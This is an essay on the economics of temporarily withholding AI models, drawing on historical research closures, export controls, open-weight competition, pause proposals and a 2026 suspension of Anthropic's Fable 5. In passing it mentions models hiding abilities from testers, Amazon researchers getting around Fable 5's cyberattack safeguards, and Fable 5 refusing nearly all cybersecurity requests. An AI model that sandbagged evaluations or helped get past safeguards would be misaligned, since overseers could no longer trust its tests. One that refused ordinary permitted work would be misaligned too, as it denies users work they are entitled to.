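Bush's restriction was still in force during the recovery, and President Obama did not lift it until 2009. The recovery therefore shows how people get around a closure, but little about what happens when access reopens. The restriction ended up changing who did the research more than how much was done. Furman and colleagues found that the recovery came mainly from researchers at elite universities, who arranged other funding, and from those who worked with partners abroad.

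### Losing touch with the best work

Researchers who keep working during a closure may also do worse work because they don't know what others have found. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues and kept them out of many international conferences. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

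In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the other side's best research with colleagues in the same country who had relied on their own. American biochemists, for example, had drawn heavily on German work, and American biologists much less. After 1914 the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other side's research also produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination and coined fewer of the scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

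Much of this loss came from missing a very small amount of research. Scientists who had depended on the 1% of papers that were later cited most lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. Losses were largest among the most productive scientists.

Scientists seem to have cited less of the enemy's wartime work because they didn't know about it, rather than because they refused to cite it, since they went on citing enemy papers from before the war. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, many of whom were busy making weapons.

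Old reading habits returned slowly. Relative to references to work from home, the share of references to recent research from the other side was 0.22 below its pre-war level during the war, 0.25 below during the boycott, and still 0.19 below in the years after the boycott, up to 1930. Part of the lasting gap comes from the measure, which counts references to the previous five years of research, so a 1928 paper could still reflect what its author had missed in 1924. Even so, by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but the two sides' papers took until 1930 to become as similar in subject as they had been before it.

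### What changes when a substitute arrives within months

Across the four cases, yearly output often recovered within a few years, but accumulated knowledge could stay behind by the length of the delay. Companies' choice of field and scientists' contacts took a decade or more to recover, if they recovered at all.

The people in these cases had few substitutes. No other gene can substitute for the one that causes Huntington's disease. AI models are much more interchangeable, and open ones have recently trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. A biologist who wants help writing analysis code can use a slightly older model, so she doesn't have to wait or leave her field. If a team does have to wait, a four-month delay will end few three-year projects. Withholding one model should therefore mostly delay research rather than prevent it, and should delay only a little.

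A safety researcher may need a particular model's weights to find out whether it hides some of its abilities from testers. A weaker model may not behave that way at all. By the time researchers get comparable weights, the answer will be useful for later models but too late for many decisions about this one.

The wartime evidence on the top 1% of papers is another reason not to dismiss a short lag. In 1921 and 1923, German journals reached Harvard about 100 days late, close to the four-month lag that Epoch AI reported for open models. Scientists on the two sides were still citing each other far less than before the war. But the boycott also kept the scientists themselves apart, which may have contributed to the drop. People don't need to meet a model's makers to use it, though they probably do to learn how it was built.

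A general ban on open weights would resemble the historical cases more closely, because it would remove the substitutes along with the original. Large companies and elite universities would probably get vetted access, so the organisations most likely to leave would be small ones that can't get approval, much like the small patent holders in the 1940s. A ban of a few years could be long enough to make them leave, although others might later take up their work.

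### Sharing when others share

Scientists share their work partly because other scientists do. A laboratory that publishes its code gets corrections from outsiders and finds it easier to recruit. If it keeps its code private while everyone else publishes, its reputation suffers. As fewer laboratories share, those that still do benefit less, and keeping code private does less damage to a laboratory's reputation.

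The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of behaviour in 1978, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join in before they do. A small invented example applies the idea to laboratories.

Suppose a field has 100 laboratories. Ten always share their work and ten never do. The other 80 decide each year. Sharing costs a laboratory c, because it helps rivals. It brings a benefit of s multiplied by x, where x is the fraction of laboratories that shared in the previous year. So each of the 80 shares if

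x ≥ c/s

With c = 4 and s = 8, the threshold is one half. If 90 laboratories shared last year, 90 will share this year, and if only 10 did, 10 will. Either situation can last indefinitely, even though the laboratories and the costs are the same in both.

Suppose a safety rule stops some of the 90 from sharing for one year. If it covers 30 of them, the other 60 continue. That is more than half of all the laboratories, so all 90 share again when the rule ends. If it covers 45, only 45 laboratories share during that year. When the rule ends, the 80 see that fewer than half shared last year, so they don't share, even though nothing now forbids it. Only the ten that always share continue, and they are too few to bring the 80 back.

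That would be a lasting loss, because people would learn less from one another about any model released later. Funders can undo it by getting at least 40 of the 80 to share again for a year, which would bring the total to 50. The Human Genome Project's one-day rule worked partly because laboratories that broke it could expect this to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

The collapse depends on laboratories looking only at what happened last year. If they know that the rule stopped 45 of them from sharing and will end on a fixed date, they may expect sharing to resume, in which case it does. A public rule with a clear end should therefore do less damage to the habit of sharing than an equal amount of unexplained silence.

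Sharing can also collapse without any rule. If secrets become more valuable and the cost of sharing, c, rises to 7.5, the threshold is about 94%, and 90 laboratories are no longer enough to sustain sharing. If c falls to 0.5, the threshold is about 6%, so the ten that always share are enough to bring back the 80 without help. The cost of sharing matters at least as much as past closures, and in AI that cost has changed a lot.

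### AlphaFold 3

Structural biologists had a strong habit of sharing, but Google DeepMind departed from it in 2024. In 2021 the company had published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and other scientists had built extensively on them. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules, but the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could make a few predictions a day on DeepMind's website, but they couldn't freely choose which drug molecules to include.

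Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, which normally expects authors to make their code available. The journal replied in an editorial, *AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?* (2024), that private companies fund much of the world's research and often publish none of it, so journals should work with them. Within days, DeepMind had promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 for non-commercial use, and offered the weights to academics who applied.

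The Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released their own versions before DeepMind published its code. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 days afterwards, which companies could use as well.

The closure delayed some academic work by about six months and led several teams to rebuild a model that already existed, though the rebuilding gave companies access to a version, which DeepMind's terms would not have allowed. The habit of sharing survived, probably because DeepMind had a lot to lose by breaking it (in the example's terms, s was high). It wanted to publish in *Nature* and to have the respect of biologists. An AI company that announces a chatbot on its own website doesn't have to meet a journal's requirements.

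### What AI companies publish

Companies have become more secretive about how they build general AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, its architecture and how the company had trained it. In 2017, Google had published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and its competitors built their products on it. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Heikkilä and Morris, Financial Times, April 2025) reported that Google DeepMind now placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and required more internal review before researchers could publish. DeepMind said that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

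The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the drop comes from tougher questions and a different set of companies, so it overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. But Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, fell from 60 to 31.

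Meta also became less committed to publishing weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were good for Meta and safer for the world. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Pivot From Open Source to Money-Making AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta was working on a model it might keep closed and charge for. Meta was retreating from opening its best models by default, but it had not decided to stop publishing weights altogether.

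After releasing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI published no weights for a language model for more than five years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes.

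In 2026 Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all released strong open models, and Raschka's December comparison includes one from Amazon. So at least some developers can return to publishing weights after years of not doing so. This is consistent with the threshold example, where c falls once a competitor has published something nearly as good, because a company then gives away less by publishing its own model.

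People often use "openness" in AI to mean both publishing a model's weights and disclosing how it was trained. Several companies now publish weights they would once have kept private, but many disclose less about their data and methods. A hospital can use published weights to run a model on its own computers, but a university can't learn from them how to build the next one. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training method in *Nature* in September 2025, but it left out much of the data.

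### Commerce or safety?

No American law stopped OpenAI, Google or Meta from publishing in these years, so mandatory safety restrictions can't explain why the companies became more secretive. They might still have chosen secrecy for safety reasons. Williams had a comparison group for genes, but nobody has one that would separate the companies' safety reasons from their commercial ones, so the best evidence is what people at the companies said.

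OpenAI gave both reasons, competition and safety, in its GPT-4 report. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important one for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent, 2023). DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts about AlphaFold 3. But Pushmeet Kohli, who led its scientific work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against the drug business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

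Meta's case is less clear. Zuckerberg mentioned new safety concerns in his 2025 letter, but in his 2024 essay he had pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't make its money by selling access to models. If Meta now wants to sell access, giving away its best weights would cost it much more money than before, regardless of its views on safety.

Commercial motives probably explain most of the decline in sharing so far. Executives' admissions of such motives deserve some weight, because a safety motive would sound better. Critics of safety restrictions therefore shouldn't blame the restrictions for secrecy that companies chose for profit. But defenders of a temporary restriction can't count on the old habits of sharing to return when it ends, because the commercial reasons for secrecy will remain.

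The effect of a new restriction also depends on whom it covers. If a company that already keeps its weights and methods private withholds one more model, other developers have no new reason to stop sharing. But a ban on open weights would stop the companies that still publish them, and competition from those companies seems to have helped persuade OpenAI to release open weights again.

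## Competitive positions that change during a delay

If an AI company withholds a model for a year, its customers may move to a competitor and build their software around the competitor's model. Opponents of delay make the same argument about countries, warning that if American companies hold back, much of the world will build on Chinese models. Either change could outlast the delay. But customers who leave one company usually go to another, so part of the first company's loss is a gain for other companies.

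### Why customers may not come back

Suppose a new model would save a firm g a year compared with the one it uses now. The advantage will last T years before something better comes along, and changing over costs K once. The firm should switch if

gT > K

Suppose a firm would save 20 a year by using a new model, but switching costs 30 because staff have to rewrite software and test everything again. The firm should switch if the advantage lasts two years, since it would save 40, but not if it lasts only one. A company that returns to the market after a delay therefore needs a better model than the one its old customers now use to win them back, and when models improve quickly, its advantage may not last long enough to cover the cost of switching.

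K is small for Penda Health in Kenya because its tool works with any suitable model. It is much larger for a bank that has adapted a model to its own documents and spent months getting the adapted model approved by its compliance department. Programmers also write tools for the models most people use, which increases K and gives new customers a reason to choose the same models.

Companies also learn by serving customers. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied memory chip makers in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). Costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's production experience doubled, and a firm learned roughly three times as much from making a chip as from another firm making one. A chip maker that stopped for a year would have fallen behind, but by less than a full year, because it would still have learned something from the others. AI companies may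 learn from their users faster or slower than chip makers learned from production.

Engineers and investors can also leave during a delay, and they may not return when it ends. Many small patent holders subject to secrecy orders in the 1940s had still not returned to their fields ten years after the orders ended.

### Whose loss?

Suppose an export rule costs an American company an order that would have earned it $30 million. A European company gets the order and earns the same $30 million, but its product is worth $10 million less to the customer because it suits them slightly less well. The world as a whole has lost $10 million, a third of what the American company lost.

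The American company, and perhaps the American government, would count the whole $30 million as a cost of the rule. An estimate of the cost to humanity should include only the $10 million. In the earlier inequality for waiting, b and S are therefore larger for a company that fears losing its market than for the world.

If a delay shifts a competitive advantage from one AI developer to another, the shift can still matter to everyone if the winner behaves differently from the loser, for instance by testing its models less carefully or supplying a hostile army. It also matters if the loser goes out of business and the survivors raise their prices.

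### Satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, and engineers from American companies helped investigate. Officials alleged that their advice had also helped China's missile programme. Congress responded in 1998 by putting commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons. The satellites stayed under those rules until 2014.

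American manufacturers soon lost a large share of the world market, although estimates of the loss vary. A trade group said the share had dropped from 75% to 45% in nearly two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reported a fall from 83% to 50%. The official figures, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), are 63% for 1996–98 and 41% for 2002–05.

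In 2003 the operator Arabsat bought two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that American export rules would delay delivery, The Space Review reported. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the rules. The French company Alcatel began to offer "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no controlled American parts, and its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

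The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that American space companies lost an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, claimed losses of $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, a yearly average more than three times the bureau's, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

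Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the controls get too much of the blame. The share fell most just after the dot-com crash, when several American satellite companies went bankrupt. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the "before" figures for 1996–98 include satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the arms rules also applied. He thinks Europe and China would have built up their own industries even without the controls.

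His best evidence is that the American share later recovered. Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) quoted William Reinsch, a trade lobbyist, as saying of the lost business, "This is market share that is permanently lost." By 2013 the American share was 69%, higher than before the controls, which were still in force. Given the lag between order and launch, customers had probably placed many of those orders before Reinsch spoke. The ITAR-free satellites had nearly disappeared from the market by then, and investigators found that the most profitable of them had contained controlled American parts all along.

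The market share recovered before the rule changed, though Hoffner concedes that it might have been higher still without the controls. Some other effects may have lasted longer. In the official survey, 100 organisations said that export controls had led them to drop or alter a line of space business, and 23 said they had moved production or research abroad. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, complained in 2010 that European companies were drawing away some of the best scientists and engineers. China developed its own satellite platform and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

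The reform of 2014 can't tell us whether Chinese customers would have returned, because it left American companies barred from selling to them.

### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it. The government eased the rules in stages from 1996 (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*) and published much simpler ones in January 2000 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001).

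Shortly before that, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. That was 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, partly funded the research.

Their most striking case, taken from a report by a government advisory committee, was a German company called Brokat. German banks couldn't get strong encryption in American web browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. This gave Brokat a way into the wider market for internet banking software. It took half of the European market, and by then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. But Brokat went bankrupt in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

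A count of foreign products shows that the controls didn't keep encryption from foreigners, but it doesn't measure how much business American companies lost. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, although the controls may have discouraged companies from improving its security.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count 17 years later. It found 546 foreign products, including very few of those from 1999. The United States had 304 products, Germany was second with 112, and American products were the most widely used. But the American share of all products had fallen from 59% in the 1997 survey to 35%. That decline is hard to interpret because the lists were collected differently, a hobbyist's program counts as much as an iPhone, and much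 of the fall may have come after the controls ended.

The encryption rules did more lasting harm to internet security than to American sales. To sell abroad, American companies had made deliberately weak versions of their encryption. Many web servers went on supporting these long after the rules changed, which helped only attackers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that an attacker could use the weak versions to break into connections to about 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular.

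### Chinese and American open models

Before Kimi K3 came out, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its AI capability index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Among open models, however, Chinese developers had more downloads on Hugging Face than American developers in the year to August 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found shares of about 17% and just under 16%. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief, reported that 63% of the new fine-tuned models uploaded to the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

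Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a single automated system can download the same file thousands of times. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, published data on its traffic in *State of AI* (2025), a report with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models handled 1.2% of the traffic in one week in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year. Closed models still handled about 70%. A more recent @IT headline, on an article about RedMonk's argument, put Chinese models at over 60% of the models companies use.

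These shares depend heavily on whose traffic they include. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so K is close to zero for them. A large bank's traffic would probably look quite different. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, said in January 2026 that open models from all countries generate one token in four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

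This shift shows how fast users can leave, although safety restrictions didn't cause it. The share rose from 1% to nearly 30% in about a year, and it can presumably fall again if American companies publish better models. The fine-tuned models may be slower to change because people have put work into them. A firm that kept its training data can repeat the fine-tuning on another model, but a firm that downloaded someone else's fine-tuned model has to wait for that person to redo it.

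### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

According to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026), Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 rattled investors, and officials in Washington began talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI.

A ban on Chinese open models was reportedly meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions, saying that officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese systems and that the administration would look for intellectual property theft. Huang replied that American firms should be free to use Chinese models and that fears of hidden backdoors in them were mistaken, Tom's Hardware reported.

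The open-weights letter appeared that week. One signatory, the software company Replit, builds its product on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). He had also found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design.

The satellite rules made it harder for American companies to sell, while a ban of this kind would have stopped them from buying. Moonshot would have lost American customers, but its weights would have stayed available everywhere else, including to Replit's foreign competitors. American firms would have had to use weaker open models or more expensive closed ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, at 47.7, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, the model before K3.

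Supporters could answer that American developers of open models need customers to improve, and that a protected home market would supply them. Governments have used this argument for new industries for centuries, sometimes successfully. Supporters would be accepting the loss to Replit in exchange for a stronger American position later, but that benefit won't arrive if the protected companies never catch up.

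### Keeping a lead by withholding

A country can lose its competitive position by publishing a model's weights as well as by holding back. A rival with enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it, which is why Withers expected countries with weaker models to gain most. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's licence forbade military use.

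The U.S. Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) recommended easing the controls on ordinary communications satellites, because other countries sold equivalents and the controls did little for security. But it also warned that a country with little experience in space could use such satellites to build its first military communications or jamming systems.

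The departments' solution was to move these satellites to a more flexible list, under which officials could still check who was buying them and why. A similar check is possible with hosted access to AI models, but not with published weights.

The seven-month gap on the index suggests that American companies have a lead to protect. If they had published every frontier model on the day they finished it, Chinese companies could have used each one immediately and distilled it without limit, instead of going through an API where the owner might notice. Withholding models has not stopped them, and part of the gap may be due to American limits on chip exports. But an average of seven months could matter a great deal if the capability is finding flaws in an enemy's software.

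A country protects a lead in capability by keeping model weights private, but gains a lead in use by publishing them. It could pursue some of both by publishing models a few months late. Given the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open models, a four-month-old model would give rivals little they couldn't get elsewhere, and it might still be good enough to win users.

### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

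In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they supported slowing the development of new models. Smaller competitors suspected that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies.

David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which has funding from the United Arab Emirates and builds open models. He estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that in a freeze, whoever has the strongest model today "is going to dominate the market share". OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a freeze could preserve the current ranking just as investors were deciding where to put their money.

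Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects smaller companies that can't compete on quality to sell to a leading company or shut down. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a blanket slowdown arranged in private would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers.

Whether they are right depends on whom the freeze covers. Epoch AI measures frontier progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year on its index, so a six-month lag is about seven points. If everyone stops for a year, Bellamy's institute will still be seven points behind, and the leaders will have sold the best product for another year. If the rule instead caps capability at the level of today's best model, the institute can keep working and should catch up in about six months. A freeze on releases alone would be worst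 for the institute, because the leaders could keep improving their models in private.

President Trump opposes a slowdown for the opposite reason, that it would let China catch up. He and Frosst must be describing different policies, because American companies lose their lead under a freeze that binds only them but keep it under one that binds everybody.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow development. According to NPR, the plaintiffs say that this will delay improvements to the AI subscriptions they pay for. Such a delay could harm consumers even if the freeze leaves every company in the same position, so their complaint is different from Frosst's.

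American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who agree to compete less for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Congress could order a slowdown without this antitrust problem. That would also answer Frosst's objection to private coordination, but not his objection to a blanket rule.

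Supporters of pacing argue mostly about safety and less about market share. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make the models safer, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. He wants any agreement with China to be either strictly verifiable or so limited that cheating would not be a mortal military threat. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze with Beijing.

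If Amodei is right about the risk, a less competitive market for a year or two is worth accepting. Tristan Watkins of the IT company Advania UK told TechRadar that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend far more on safety than their competitors. On that view, it may not be bad if they stay ahead. One would expect a leading company to make the same argument, although Watkins doesn't work for one.

### Seventeen changes of lead

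The leading AI model has changed often since early 2024, which suggests that a lost lead is not hard to regain. From February 2024 to the middle of 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 held the lead longest, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

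Counting changes in the record-holding model can overstate how insecure companies' positions are, because a company can overtake its own model. Epoch AI lists o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro as successive record holders in 2024 and 2025. Google made Gemini and OpenAI made the other four models, so two of the four changes were from one OpenAI model to another.

The margins are also small. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points, roughly Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over o1. The uncertainty in Gemini's score spans almost five points, so some changes of lead may be little more than measurement error between models of nearly equal ability.

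The record fits a small group of companies that are close together and keep passing one another. Losing first place matters little to a company in that group, since it can regain the lead with its next model. The record doesn't show that a company outside the group can join it. Moonshot came close with Kimi K3, which suggests that joining is possible, but a company that drops out for lack of money or engineers may find it much harder to catch up than one that has slipped to second.

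It also does not cover customers, who may keep using a model long after it has lost first place or leave it while it is still ahead.

The companies that regained the lead had kept training new models while they were behind. A company that withholds one model can also keep training. It may lose some customers, but it keeps its engineers and computers and can compete again with its next model. A company that has to stop training while its competitors continue doesn't have this protection, and none of the 17 changes shows how long it would take to recover.

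## Whether temporary restrictions end

A company that withholds one model can compete again with its next, but nobody benefits from the withheld model until someone opens access to it. The argument for waiting assumes that this will happen if the model proves harmless. In the earlier publication example, with perfect tests and no other lasting loss, waiting was better than publishing by 5 units. Now suppose there is a chance r that a harmless model stays closed for good. On average, waiting then loses a further

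r × (1 − p)V = r × 0.9 × 50 = 45r

This cancels the advantage of 5 when r is one ninth, or about 11%. With these invented numbers, someone who is only 85% confident that the restriction will end on time should publish now.

### Reasons to keep a restriction too long

Like a drug regulator, an official deciding whether to lift a restriction on an AI model will probably hear more about the harm from lifting it than about the harm from waiting. Suppose lifting it would bring benefits worth 6, but would cause a loss of 100 if the model is harmful. If we ignore what the official could learn by waiting, they should lift it once the chance of harm falls below 6%. But if the public would blame them for all of the harm and only a fifth of the missed benefits, it is safer for their career to wait until the chance falls below 1.2%. If the chance starts at 10% and research halves it every year, an official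 who feared blame would lift the restriction at the fourth annual review, three years later than one who cared only about the public good.

Research may not halve the chance of harm, though. Much of the evidence that a product is safe comes from people using it without trouble, and nobody can collect that evidence while use is banned. If the chance of harm stays at 10% for lack of new evidence, neither official ever lifts the restriction. Hosted or vetted access provides some of that evidence, but it reveals less about what people would do with the weights.

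A restriction also gives the people who profit from it a reason to keep it. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes often win against large groups with small ones. Suppose ten approved companies each earn an extra $10 million a year because their competitors can't use a model, while a million excluded users each miss out on $200. The users lose $200 million and the companies gain only $100 million, but the companies are more likely to lobby, because a company might well hire a lobbyist over $10 million and nobody hires one over $200. DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI courses, raised a related worry in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, that companies might capture the review process and only a few models would get through it.

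A developer that sells access to its own model has the opposite incentive, since it loses revenue every day the model is off the market. If it pauses voluntarily, the greater danger may be that it resumes too soon.

### Would people restart a valuable technology?

Some people worry that a pause in AI development itself would become permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models when to launch AI far more capable than humans and lists ways a pause could backfire. One is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", meaning that governments keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

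Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, they think "not today" and set a new date, then do the same when that one arrives. The delays could also continue without anyone being inconsistent. If the people with influence are always fairly young and healthy, it may be in their interest to wait a few decades for a safer launch. By then, other fairly young and healthy people have taken over, and it's in their interest to wait too.

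He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A leading company that pauses alone has an incentive to resume once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. He also thinks officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons are less likely to leave it in place forever than a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful.

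Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), she writes that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. If the technology is as good as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let her put it out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks that those who fear permanence trust the judgement of future people too little, though she allows that she may be missing something. Holly Elmore, who argues for a pause in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, also thinks humanity is very likely to build human-level AI eventually, unless some other catastrophe sets civilisation back.

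In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, published on 30 November, the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) gave nearly the opposite view. wolajacy argues that recent progress has depended on a huge increase in investment, which in turn depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would frighten investors, and their money would be hard to win back, so further progress would depend only on gradual improvements in computer chips. This is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but only a weak reason to think AI development would never restart, because better chips would keep making it cheaper to try again. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times.

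Grace's reply is strongest when someone is free to restart. High demand for AI would put pressure on a global ban, but companies would still need permission to train a model. She also claims only that a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, which is consistent with a wait of fifteen years.

Some proposals would make restarting slow on purpose. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 plan by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones. People could go on using today's AI, and cheating would be difficult. But when the pause ended, manufacturers would have to resume making training chips, so training couldn't quickly return to full scale.

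Access is much easier to restore when a company has withheld a finished model, because the company can publish the weights in an afternoon. But the model goes out of date while it is withheld. If a government lifts its restriction after three years, as promised, hardly anyone may still want the model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

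Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. Its older models stayed available.

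Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restriction the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Neither the law firm nor Anthropic mentioned an end date.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic said the government's letter included no details of the security concern. The company tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders couldn't easily check it because the report wasn't public.

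Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, and its *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. They included people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. Stamos also feared that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

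They were less convincing about how much defenders had lost. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes them saying that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting security flaws. They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and the Chinese open model Kimi had similar abilities to those described in the Amazon report. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use those models instead, but defenders could use them too and probably lost little in less than three weeks.

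Fable 5 had also been of little use for security work to begin with. *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) reported that many experts found it blocked essentially any request related to cybersecurity. The few defenders who had been using Mythos 5 presumably had the most to lose.

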